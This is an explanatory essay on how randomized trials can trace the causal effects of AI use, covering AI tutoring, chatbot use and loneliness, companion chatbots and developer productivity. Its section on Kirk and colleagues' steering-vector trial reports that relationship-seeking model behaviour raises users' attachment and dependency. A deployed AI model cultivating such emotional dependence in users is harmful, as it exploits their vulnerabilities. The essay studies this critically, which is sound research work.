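The tests also differ. In India, an outside agency wrote a test for each grade based on the school curriculum, and the supervisors assigned practice on the same curriculum. MAP covers a wider range, which usually makes gains from particular lessons harder to see. But Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose each student's exercises, so the Tennessee result may have a similar advantage. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from the state's own test, which Khan Academy doesn't use to choose exercises.

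Some of the gap may come from the choice of units and schools. The Tennessee figure uses the spread of scores among all students in the schools. Using the narrower spread among remedial students raises it from 0.0079 to 0.0109 SD per hour. The Indian figure leaves out six schools where students seem to have cheated on the first test, four of which had dropped out of the supervised programme. Including these six schools lowers the ITT to 0.326 SD and the extra use to 16.8 hours, which still gives 0.019 SD per hour. Different choices could reduce the ratio between the countries to about two, but could not eliminate the gap.

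More than half of the registered students in India are missing from the analysis, so the result may not hold for all of them. The share missing was similar in both groups. One of the three researchers works at Khan Academy, but an independent agency wrote the tests and outside proctors supervised them.

The Indian trial also has an observed dose-response curve that agrees with the experiment. A straight line through the schools' results predicts a difference of 0.465 SD between a school with 47.4 minutes of practice a week and a school with none, which is also about 0.019 SD per hour. The agreement doesn't show much about whether such curves are trustworthy, because control schools cluster near zero practice and supervised schools cluster far above it, so the line mostly repeats the randomized comparison. Practice also varied among the supervised schools, from about 25 to more than 65 minutes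 a week, but the amount depended on how well each school could fit the sessions in, and a school that does this well may also teach well.

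## Does heavy chatbot use make people lonelier?

Dose-response curves that show harm need the same scrutiny as those that show benefit. In March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week randomized experiment on ChatGPT use. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more emotionally, but the experiment did not randomly assign how much time each person spent.

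Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, analysed 981 people in nine randomly assigned conditions, which combined three modes with three tasks. People either typed to the chatbot, spoke to a version with a formal, neutral voice, or spoke to one with a livelier, "engaging" voice. Within each mode, they received a personal topic each day (such as a treasured memory), a practical topic each day (such as budgeting), or no topic. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and let them use it for longer if they liked.

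On average, people were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialized less. Every group used the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

### Minutes that people chose

In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues sorted participants into tenths by total time spent using ChatGPT. Among the heaviest users, socializing fell while emotional dependence and problematic use rose. Cathy Fang, the trial's first author, warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

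Differences in how much people socialized at the start can't explain the fall in socialization among heavy users. More isolated people did use the chatbot more, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.09 between starting socialization and time spent. People who started low also tended to rise a little, with a correlation of −0.069 between starting level and change, perhaps because unusual scores drift back towards the average. Multiplying these two correlations gives +0.006, so starting levels alone would lead us to expect a tiny rise among heavy users. The observed correlation between time spent and the change in socialization was −0.217.

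But that does not settle which came first, because people's lives also change during the month. Suppose 100 people all start with a loneliness score of 2 on the trial's scale of 1 to 4, and each daily minute with the chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.02. In the first week, 20 of them go through a break-up, which raises their loneliness to 3 and leads them to chat for 15 minutes a day. The others chat for 5 minutes. The 20 end at 2.7 and the others at 1.9, so loneliness appears to rise by 0.08 for each daily minute, even though chatting left everyone less lonely than they would otherwise have been. Adjusting for starting loneliness changes nothing, because everyone started at 2.

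The adjustment has a different flaw for emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers first measured these at the end of week one, so the "starting" scores may already reflect some harm from the chatbot.

The loneliness slope also depends on which other variables the analysis includes. When Fang and colleagues added participants' traits, the coefficient on use fell from 0.034 to 0.01 and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the slope reflects differences in traits between heavier and lighter users. But if chatting changes a trait, such as how much people trust the chatbot, adjusting for that trait could remove part of a real effect.

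Dropout adds another uncertainty. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and kept 981, partly because they excluded anyone who had fewer than ten conversations in the assigned mode. The results therefore omit people who quit early, whether because the chatbot upset them or because they no longer needed it.

### Did loneliness follow the minutes?

Random assignment changed how long people used the chatbot. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while the two voice groups averaged 5.56 and 6.16. If more time with the chatbot causes loneliness, the voice groups should have ended up lonelier than the group that typed.

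Fang and colleagues' March analysis seems to show the opposite, with less loneliness and less emotional dependence in the voice groups. However, that analysis holds minutes of use constant, which biases the comparison just as holding coding hours constant does for Copilot. Suppose the chatbot affects nobody's loneliness, but lonely people type for 6 minutes a day or speak for 8, while other people type for 4 or speak for 6. At 6 minutes a day, an analyst would compare lonely people who type with people who speak and are less lonely, and would wrongly conclude that voice reduces loneliness.

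The results probably also look more precise than they are. The March tables cover only 981 people but list 4,896 residual degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent observations left after fitting the model), so the analysis seems to count each person about five times. If so, its standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2, and a result that appears to be 3 standard errors from zero may be only 1.3 away.

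Phang and colleagues chart the changes in each mode without adjusting for minutes of use, but don't give the numbers. In a revised version of the trial's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues report that more voluntary use still predicted worse outcomes. They found no main effects of the assigned conditions, so the extra minutes produced by random assignment had no detectable effect on outcomes.

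This is only weak evidence against reading the slope as harm, because random assignment changed daily minutes so little. If each extra daily minute raised loneliness by 0.03 point, the voice groups' extra 1.2 to 1.8 minutes would raise it by 0.04 to 0.05 point. With about 327 people in each mode, and an SD of 0.4 point in final scores after adjusting for starting scores, the standard error of a difference between two modes would be about 0.03 point. The trial would usually miss an effect that small.

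Voice would be a poor instrument even in a much larger trial, because it changes more than how long people use the chatbot. Among people with no assigned topic, for example, those with the engaging voice spent more of their conversations on small talk. Suppose hearing a voice lowers loneliness by 0.05 point however long people talk, and extra minutes have no effect. Dividing −0.05 by the extra 1.8 minutes would give about −0.03 point per minute, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that longer conversations relieve loneliness. The minutes also aren't quite comparable between groups, since people type and speak at different speeds, and people in the voice groups could do both.

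The lottery does give good evidence of selection into voice mode. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to detect emotional content, such as seeking support, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most types appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Among people assigned a mode by lottery, they found no clear sign that those who spoke were more emotional than those who typed. People who want emotional conversations seem to choose voice for them.

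### Randomizing how much a model seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, December 2025) reports a trial in which the dose was of a different kind, the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behavior, such as expressing emotions, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in the user.

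The researchers set this dose with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the full pattern (+1) makes the model very warm, subtracting it (−1) makes it cold and formal, and 0 leaves it unchanged. They tested five settings on Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose in a straight line with the setting, while the model's answers stayed about equally coherent.

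The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a setting. They had conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones:

| Outcome | Difference with a warm model |
|---|---|
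| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1. Participants were randomly assigned to settings, so selection does not explain this bend. The peak's exact position is uncertain because Kirk and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaves like a setting of about +0.28. By their curve, making such a model somewhat warmer would increase attachment, but making it extremely warm might not.

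The health results are fairly precise averages, and they make it unlikely that a month with a warm model instead of a cold one changes the average adult's emotional health by much more than 0.05 SD. They do not show the effect of longer use, which can vary independently of the model's warmth, because every group had the same schedule of short sessions. If chatbots harm people by taking time away from friends, that harm would be about the same at every warmth setting and would cancel out of the comparison.

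The assigned topic made a small difference. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11 lower). That could mean emotional conversations did harm or political ones helped.

### One session and a month of sessions

To find out which, Kirk and colleagues used a second study, in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed emotional topics had about the same emotional health as that group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

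As the researchers acknowledge, participants were randomized within each study but not between one session and a month of sessions. Both studies recruited from the same pool, and similar shares of participants finished (89% and 87%), so the groups may well have been similar. But people who are willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may still differ from people who sign up for one conversation, and that could easily produce a difference of around 0.1 SD in emotional health. The published figures are also not quite consistent, because the gain from political conversations is given as 0.09 SD with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, which is centred on about 0.17.

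At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. In the month-long study, 44% did so, and participants had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had only one session. Repeated conversations may have made them attached to the model, but people who signed up for a month may also have been more prone to attachment from the start.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who enjoyed the model less as the month went on but felt sadder about stopping. They call this pattern a signal of dependency, and 23% of participants showed it. They estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. This comparison is randomized, so it is better evidence of an effect on attachment than the goodbye rates are. But the pattern isn't a diagnosis, because sadness about stopping rose in every group, mostly in the last week,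 and some people will show opposite trends by chance when the ratings are few and noisy.

### Replika against word games

A trial with a control group that doesn't use AI can test whether chatting itself does harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to text with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The study found that chatting had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

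The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.15 SD. Adjusting for starting scores could reduce it to about 0.09 SD if those scores correlate at 0.8 with the final ones. Even then, the trial could easily miss a harm or benefit of 0.15 SD.

Word games were a sensible control for novelty and the study's daily routine, but they also take up 10 minutes that someone might have spent with a friend. As in the steering trial, any harm from lost time would affect both groups equally, so the comparison mainly tests whether the conversations themselves help or hurt.

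People might also become hooked on the chatbot and lose time to it later. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Guingrich and Graziano checked four weeks after the trial ended and found that word games were more habit-forming than Replika. This is reassuring about ordinary adults whom researchers ask to try a companion chatbot, but less so about people who seek one out.

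Guingrich and Graziano found that, within the Replika group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. However, nobody randomized how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and the measure counts helpful and harmful effects alike, so it doesn't show who was worse off.

### A year on Character.AI

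Researchers have to rely on observation to study longer use by people who chose a companion chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It concludes that sustained use is associated with lower well-being, mainly through less time with other people.

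How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. After adjusting for starting well-being and later use, the coefficient was −0.03 (p = 0.51). The negative result comes from an indirect path with two links. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people who used them intensively a year later reported lower well-being *in the same survey*. Multiplying the coefficients for these two links gives an indirect association of −0.03 SD in well-being for each SD of starting use.

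Reverse causation could produce this path without any harm from chatbots. Suppose habits persist, so that use at the start of the year predicts later use with a coefficient of 0.4, and that people who became unhappy during the year turned to chatbots, which gives a coefficient of −0.07 between later use and later well-being. The product is about −0.03, as in the study, even though chatbots affected nobody. The first coefficient links earlier use to later use, but the second compares two answers from the same day.

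The evidence that chatbots displace human contact has the same weakness. People who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only at follow-up. Someone whose closest friend moved away during the year would see people less, feel worse and perhaps use chatbots more. Cases like this could produce both correlations, whichever causal direction the researchers assume.

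The loss of 63% of the sample makes the results even harder to interpret. Most of the people from the first survey had left the recruitment platform by the second. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they acknowledge that they can't remove bias from causes they didn't record. If the people whom chatbots harmed most were also the hardest to reach for the second survey, the study would understate the harm.

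### Selection, harm or both

Loneliness and chatbot use may well increase each other, as *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* suggested. Even if chatbots do make people lonelier, part of the slope could still come from lonelier people choosing to use them more. In the heart trials, even placebo capsules had a steep dose-response curve.

For ordinary adults over a few weeks, selection seems the better explanation for most of the slope. The loneliness slope shrank when Fang and colleagues controlled for traits, and none of the randomized comparisons found a clear effect on loneliness. But those comparisons involve about 5 to 10 minutes of use a day, and most can't detect displacement, so they are weak evidence about someone who spends several hours a day with a companion chatbot for years.

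Randomized evidence also supports part of a possible route to harm. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models increase attachment and the desire for future AI companionship. If people act on that desire and see their friends less, a health effect might appear only after the trial has ended. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, and the Replika follow-up gives some reason to doubt it for people who didn't seek out a companion.

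### A large harm behind a small average

Even a trial with the right dose and length could miss harm to a vulnerable minority. Phang and colleagues make this point about emotional use of ChatGPT, which is concentrated among a small number of people. Suppose a chatbot harms 2% of users badly and helps everyone else very slightly:

| Group | Effect on each person's well-being | Contribution to the average |
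|---|---|---|
| 2% of users | −1 SD | −0.0200 SD |
| 98% of users | +0.02 SD | +0.0196 SD |
| Everyone | | −0.0004 SD |

The average effect is nearly zero, but among a million users, 20,000 would be worse off by one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 16th.

If the chatbot did nothing for the other 98%, the average effect would be −0.02 SD, which is still very hard to detect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the interval for emotional health extends 0.05 SD either side of zero. The trial would have needed about 13 times as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD. Even a harm of 2.5 SD to 2% of people would be consistent with the interval, because 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05. In the sample of 2,028, 2% is about 41 people, or roughly 8 at each setting.

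Researchers could instead count the people who get much worse. Suppose changes in well-being follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and the chatbot lowers well-being by 3 SD for 2% of users. About 39 people in every 1,000 would then decline by more than 2 SD, compared with 23 in a control group. With 1,000 people in each group, that difference is about 2.1 standard errors, while the difference in averages is 1.3. But if the harm to those 2% is 1 SD, counting large declines works no better than comparing averages.

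Looking only at the heaviest users doesn't avoid the problem, because a researcher can't pick out their counterparts in the control group. A researcher could do better by recruiting people who earlier research suggests are vulnerable. If such people made up 40% of a trial instead of 2%, a harm of 1 SD to each of them would lower the average by 0.4 SD, which a trial of about 200 people would probably detect. But researchers could hardly justify asking people they expect to be harmed to use a chatbot more, so they would probably have to ask a random half of existing users to use it less.

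## Which study designs can trace a causal curve?

Asking a random half of users to cut down on AI only works if they agree, and the people who value the system most are the most likely to refuse. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports METR's first trial, which randomized whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in open-source projects. The developers listed and described every task before randomization, so having AI couldn't lead them to split one job into several and look more productive. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

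In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Neither result rules out an effect of zero.

### Refusing to work without AI

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

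Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 10% less with it, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a saving of 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. That is correct for the submitted tasks, because AI was still assigned to them at random, but it understates the saving across all ten.

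The 67% could be misleading too. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either long task, AI made two extra tasks worth doing rather than saving 36 hours, and those tasks may not have been very valuable. Some developers told METR that they now attempt different kinds of work because they have AI.

After the lottery, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

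METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true benefit, but this refers only to the likely direction of the bias. AI could still have saved the new developers less than 4%, since chance alone could have turned a small slowdown into that result. The conclusion also assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most, and in the first trial they were wrong about whether it sped them up at all.

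An outside analyst used METR's published data to see how the effect varied. Before each lottery, developers had estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. AI cut the time by an estimated 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks and 6% overall. Their forecasts therefore seem somewhat predictive, which supports METR's view of the withheld tasks. The support is weak, though, because the analyst gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast.

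The same analyst calculated that the overall saving would be about 20% if half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those in the data. This shows how much the missing work could matter, but nobody can determine its actual effect from the submitted tasks.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might bring back reluctant developers. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

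### Assigning several doses

The most direct way to trace a causal curve is to assign three or more doses at random. Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues (2023) did this in *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning*, using educational software that predates AI chatbots. According to J-PAL's *Does EdTech Substitute for Traditional Learning?*, the trial covered 6,000 third-graders in Russia. Some students did only traditional homework, while others replaced either a small or a larger share of it with the software. The low dose improved learning compared with none, but raising it to the higher dose made no difference or did harm. A trial with only two groups would have missed this bend, just as Kirk and colleagues would have missed the peak in attachment with only two levels of warmth.

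In the school where an hour of tutoring adds 0.2 point for keen users and 0.05 for light users, suppose the head teacher randomly assigns students to 0, 5 or 20 hours. If everyone complies, the three groups gain an average of 7, 7.625 and 9.5 points, which gives the true slope of 0.125 point per hour.

If light users assigned 20 hours stop at 8, the 20-hour group's average falls to 9.2. The three averages then show the effect of asking people to spend 0, 5 or 20 hours, rather than the effect of actually spending them.

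Detecting a bend takes a large sample. With three equally spaced doses, the bend is

(average at high dose − average at middle dose) − (average at middle dose − average at low dose)

The bend calculation counts the middle dose's average twice, which also doubles that average's chance error. If the school divides its students equally among the three doses, the standard error of the bend is about 2.1 times that of a simple comparison between two halves of the school. Detecting a bend as large as the difference between the two halves would take 4.5 times as many students as detecting that difference, or 4 times as many if half of them get the middle dose.

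### Encouragement of differing strength

People who would refuse a fixed dose may still respond to encouragement. A school could vary the strength of encouragement at random, from access alone to access with reminders or a weekly timetable slot. The different strengths would cover several parts of the curve, though each part may describe different students. The design also requires each increase in encouragement to change use substantially.

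An experiment on ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform for schools, shows what can happen when the change is small. The platform gives teachers a report on how their students did on each assignment. In the year before the experiment, students completed 63% of assignments when the teacher viewed the report and 31% when the teacher didn't. But dedicated teachers may both read more reports and get more work out of their students.

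The researchers showed some new users, chosen at random, a pop-up message urging them to read the report. They analysed the 330 teachers who went on to set a second assignment. Among teachers shown the message, 75.3% read the first report, compared with 62.8% of the others. On average, 49% of a teacher's students completed the second assignment if the teacher had been shown the message, and 41% if not. Dividing this 8-point difference by the 12.5-point difference in reading gives an implausibly large effect of about 64 percentage points for the teachers whom the message persuaded to read the report.

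A common test for a weak instrument is the F-statistic, which compares the change in use with the change that chance might produce. Researchers usually want it to be at least 10, and here it was 6.1. The researchers therefore also used the Anderson–Rubin test, which doesn't divide by the uncertain change in use. It works as follows:

1. Choose a possible effect, such as 20 percentage points.
2. Subtract it from the completion rate of every teacher who read the report, in both groups.
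3. Check whether the two groups' averages now differ by no more than chance would allow.
4. Repeat for other possible effects, and keep all the values that pass.

The values that passed ranged from 2 to 268 percentage points. Since a completion rate can't rise by more than 100 points, the experiment gives some evidence of a benefit but almost none of its size. Even the benefit is uncertain. When the researchers analysed individual students, which gives more weight to teachers with many students, the estimate fell to 4 points and was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of the teachers with the most students read the report anyway, so the message barely changed what they did.

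**Sample size.** A larger sample would help, but low take-up makes the required sample grow quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect on compliers × change in use)²

with the effect in SDs. Suppose an AI tutor raises compliers' scores by 0.2 SD:

| Change in use due to the offer | ITT | People needed in total |
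|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.2 SD | 785 |
| 50 percentage points | 0.1 SD | 3,140 |
| 25 percentage points | 0.05 SD | 12,560 |
| 12.5 percentage points | 0.025 SD | 50,240 |

Each time the change in use halves, the required sample quadruples. Reminders or training that doubled the change would cut the required sample by three-quarters, so they may be a better use of money than recruiting more people, provided they affect the outcome only by changing use.

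### Switching AI on and off for the same person

The Copilot study compared different weeks of work by the same engineers. METR's trials similarly compared tasks done by the same developers, but randomized when each developer could use AI.

The weakness of this design is that using AI on Monday may change how someone works on Tuesday. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

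Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on first use, 20% if they use it for half their tasks, and 30% if they use it for all of them, because they get better with practice. A trial that tosses a coin to decide whether AI is allowed on each task will eventually estimate a saving of about 20%. A company planning to give its developers AI for everything would need the 30% figure, so the trial's estimate would be too low. It would be too high if people gradually came to ignore the AI's advice or trust it too much.

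Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have AI, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. In any week, researchers can then make four comparisons:

| People who | Compared with people who | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Have had AI every week | Have never had it | Effect of full adoption |
| Have AI for the first time | Have never had it | Effect of first use |
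| Have had AI every week | Have it for the first time | Effect of getting used to it |
| Have just lost AI after having it every week | Have never had it | Lasting effect on unaided work |

The second and third rows add up to the first, as 10% and 20% add up to 30% in the example. A negative result in the last row would be evidence that people lose skill by relying on AI.

This design needs many participants because five periods produce ten schedules, and by the last period only the people who always or never had AI can contribute to the estimate of full adoption. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout, so updating a chatbot during the trial would violate that assumption. And people who have grown used to AI may refuse to stop using it, as some of the developers METR studied did.

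### Making the control group wait

Control participants have less reason to refuse if they know they will get the system later. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, such as exam tutors and simulated clients. A lottery decided which classes would use their tools at once and which would wait at least one term. The trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, and every control instructor introduced their tool in the next term they taught.

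Li and colleagues measured how each class's exam scores changed from earlier terms, then compared the changes between classes with and without the tools. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose 0.26 SD more in classes with the tools (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). The estimate from individual students' scores is 0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59).

The 0.26 estimate is safer because it uses whole-class averages. The individual data leave out students in the AI classes who didn't consent to share their scores. If those students tended to be weaker, leaving them out would make the tools look more effective than they were.

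Two instructors in the treatment group didn't properly introduce their tools. The main analysis drops their classes, which could reintroduce some selection bias, but analyses that keep those classes and use the lottery as an instrument give similar results. Li and colleagues also excluded ten class-terms in which students could have used AI during exams. They hadn't planned this exclusion, although it is a sensible rule for measuring what students learned.

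A delayed start gives only two points on a curve, one for no tool and one for a term with a tool. Once the control classes start using their tools in the next term, researchers can compare a second term of use with a first, but no class remains without a tool. Few classes in this trial taught with their tools for a second or third term, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the gains last. Researchers could trace more of the curve if they made different groups wait one, two or three terms, but the groups who waited longest might lose patience.

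### Randomizing the parts separately

Oreopoulos and Low could not separate Khanmigo from the practice around it because every treated student got both. In March 2026, in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a purpose-built mathematics platform called NUMI with more than 6,000 middle school students. For each student, three separate lotteries decided:

- whether an AI tutor gave hints and guided the student through mistakes, or the platform only showed a worked solution after a mistake;
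- whether the student had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on (the mastery rule);
- which of two topics the student practised.

A test about a week later covered both topics, so researchers could check for differences on material that students hadn't practised.

Because the lotteries were independent, the study could estimate the average effects of both the tutor and the rule from the same students. The estimate of how much better the two work together has a standard error twice as large, so detecting an extra benefit the size of an average effect takes four times as many students.

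Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered the test question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. This gain of about 3 percentage points is only suggestive (p = 0.065). There was almost no difference on the matching question from the other topic. Oreopoulos and colleagues put less weight on the second exercise, because the tutor and the rule both affected how many students reached it.

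The tutor also slowed students down, so under the mastery rule those who had it completed about 2.9 fewer questions in the first exercise than those who didn't. An analyst who treated questions as the dose and the tutor as an instrument would divide the tutor's effect on the chance of a correct answer (3.1 percentage points) by its effect on questions completed (−2.9), and would estimate that each extra question lowers that chance by about 1 percentage point. But the tutor changed how students dealt with their mistakes as well as how much they practised, so it violates the exclusion restriction.

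Researchers can also randomize parts of an intervention repeatedly for the same person. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomized whether students got AI feedback after practice sessions and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. When students reflected on the whole session, feedback made little difference to how useful they found it (+0.05 on a seven-point scale). Feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks raised the rating by 1.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29), compared with having neither. However, students rated only 91 of 171 sessions, and their ratings don't measure how much they learned.

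### Required, capped and chosen doses

Even a perfectly randomized dose may have a different effect from the same dose freely chosen. NUMI's mastery rule led students without the tutor to complete 4.62 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but their test scores a week later hardly changed. Some students may have guessed until they happened to get three in a row right, which they would have had little reason to do if they had chosen to keep practising. This is only weak evidence that required practice is less useful than chosen practice. Practising the first exercise without the rule or the tutor raised correct answers by only about 4 percentage points, so the benefit of a few more questions would be hard to detect.

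A cap can have the opposite effect. Suppose a keen student spends 20 hours with a tutor, and 5 of those hours add 0.5 point each while the other 15 add 0.1 each. The student gains 4 points, or 0.2 point per hour. If the school sets a limit of 5 hours, we might expect a gain of 1 point based on that average. But a student who keeps the most useful hours gains 2.5, and one who moves to another chatbot for the rest may lose nothing. A trial of the cap would correctly measure the cap's effect, which is what a school or regulator considering one needs to know, but it would not measure how useful 5 hours are to students who never wanted more.

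### What to record before the lottery

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. It warns that control groups may use AI without permission and that developers may update a model halfway through. Researchers should settle or record several things before anyone learns their assignment:

- Starting scores, past AI use and motivation, including how many hours each person expects to use the system.
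- The measure of dose, such as minutes or messages, and any cut-off for counting someone as a user, which mattered so much in the trial of AI debates before class.
- Which other AI systems people in both groups already use, and how the researchers will track that use during the trial.
- The tasks and outcomes. Li and colleagues had instructors choose their measures and describe their AI tools before the lottery.
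- The version of the model, and what the researchers will do if it changes.
- The rules for excluding people and handling missing results.
- Who declines to take part, which tasks participants withhold, and how long they expect those tasks to take with and without AI. Such a list would not show METR the true effect on the missing tasks, but it would show how many there are and how they differ from the tasks that developers submitted.

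## What may be claimed about the benefits and harms of deploying AI?

"AI tutoring works" can mean that a school should offer a tutor, that the students who use it learn more, or that every student should use it for longer. Companies, buyers and regulators make at least five different claims about deploying an AI system, and each has its own estimand.

| Claim | Estimand | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
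| Offering the system helps | Intention-to-treat effect (ITT): average outcome with the offer minus average outcome without it | A randomized offer, with everyone kept in their assigned group |
| Using it helps those who take it up | Local average treatment effect (LATE): average effect of use among compliers | A randomized offer, records of use in both groups, and the exclusion restriction |
| Using it more helps | E[Y(h) − Y(l)], the rise between two doses on the causal curve | Randomized doses, or several randomized encouragements that change similar people's hours |
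| Making everyone use it would help | Average outcome of the whole population under a requirement minus its average now | A randomized requirement that includes people who would rather refuse |
| Removing it would hurt | Average outcome of present users if they keep it minus their average if they lose it | Random withdrawal from present users, with follow-up |

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. A tutor that helps the students who choose it may confuse those who don't, so offering it would help, but requiring it might not. Taking an AI system away can also do harm even if the system never helped. Suppose a developer finished 10 tasks a week before AI, still finishes 10 after a year of using it, and would finish only 8 just after losing it because some skills have faded.

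### The students who followed the recommendation

MAP Accelerator is a Khan Academy program that uses students' MAP test scores to choose their mathematics exercises. Khan Academy recommends using it for at least 30 minutes a week. Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, who all worked at Khan Academy, studied 181,359 students in 99 American districts during the pandemic year of 2020–21 (*Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, 2022).

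| Weekly use | Students | Share | Estimated effect, compared with under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74,328 | 41.0% | Left out |
| Under 15 minutes | 82,393 | 45.4% | |
| 15–29 minutes | 16,051 | 8.9% | +0.15 SD |
| 30 minutes or more | 8,587 | 4.7% | +0.26 SD |

Khan Academy's public announcement, *Students achieve better-than-projected gains in math when they use the personalized learning* (2022), gives the size of the whole sample but not the number of students who reached 30 minutes. Laurence Holt drew attention to that number in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). He found similar claims for the rival programs DreamBox (0.20 SD), i-Ready (0.22) and IXL (0.14), each for students who used the program as recommended, and says similarly few did. He compares this to a doctor who prescribes a drug to 100 patients and finds that 95 didn't take it as prescribed.

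The estimate of 0.26 may also be wrong for the 4.7%. Reading scores also rose with weekly minutes, although mathematics exercises should teach little reading. Grimaldi and colleagues took this as a sign of hidden differences between the groups, and subtracted the gap in reading from the gap in mathematics to get their estimates. This removes the effect of anything that helps both subjects equally, such as supportive parents, but, as they acknowledge, not the effect of causes specific to mathematics. Suppose heavier users like mathematics more and, without the program, would have grown by 0.20 SD more than lighter users in mathematics and 0.05 SD more in reading. The subtraction would then give an estimated effect of 0.15 SD, even if the program taught them nothing.

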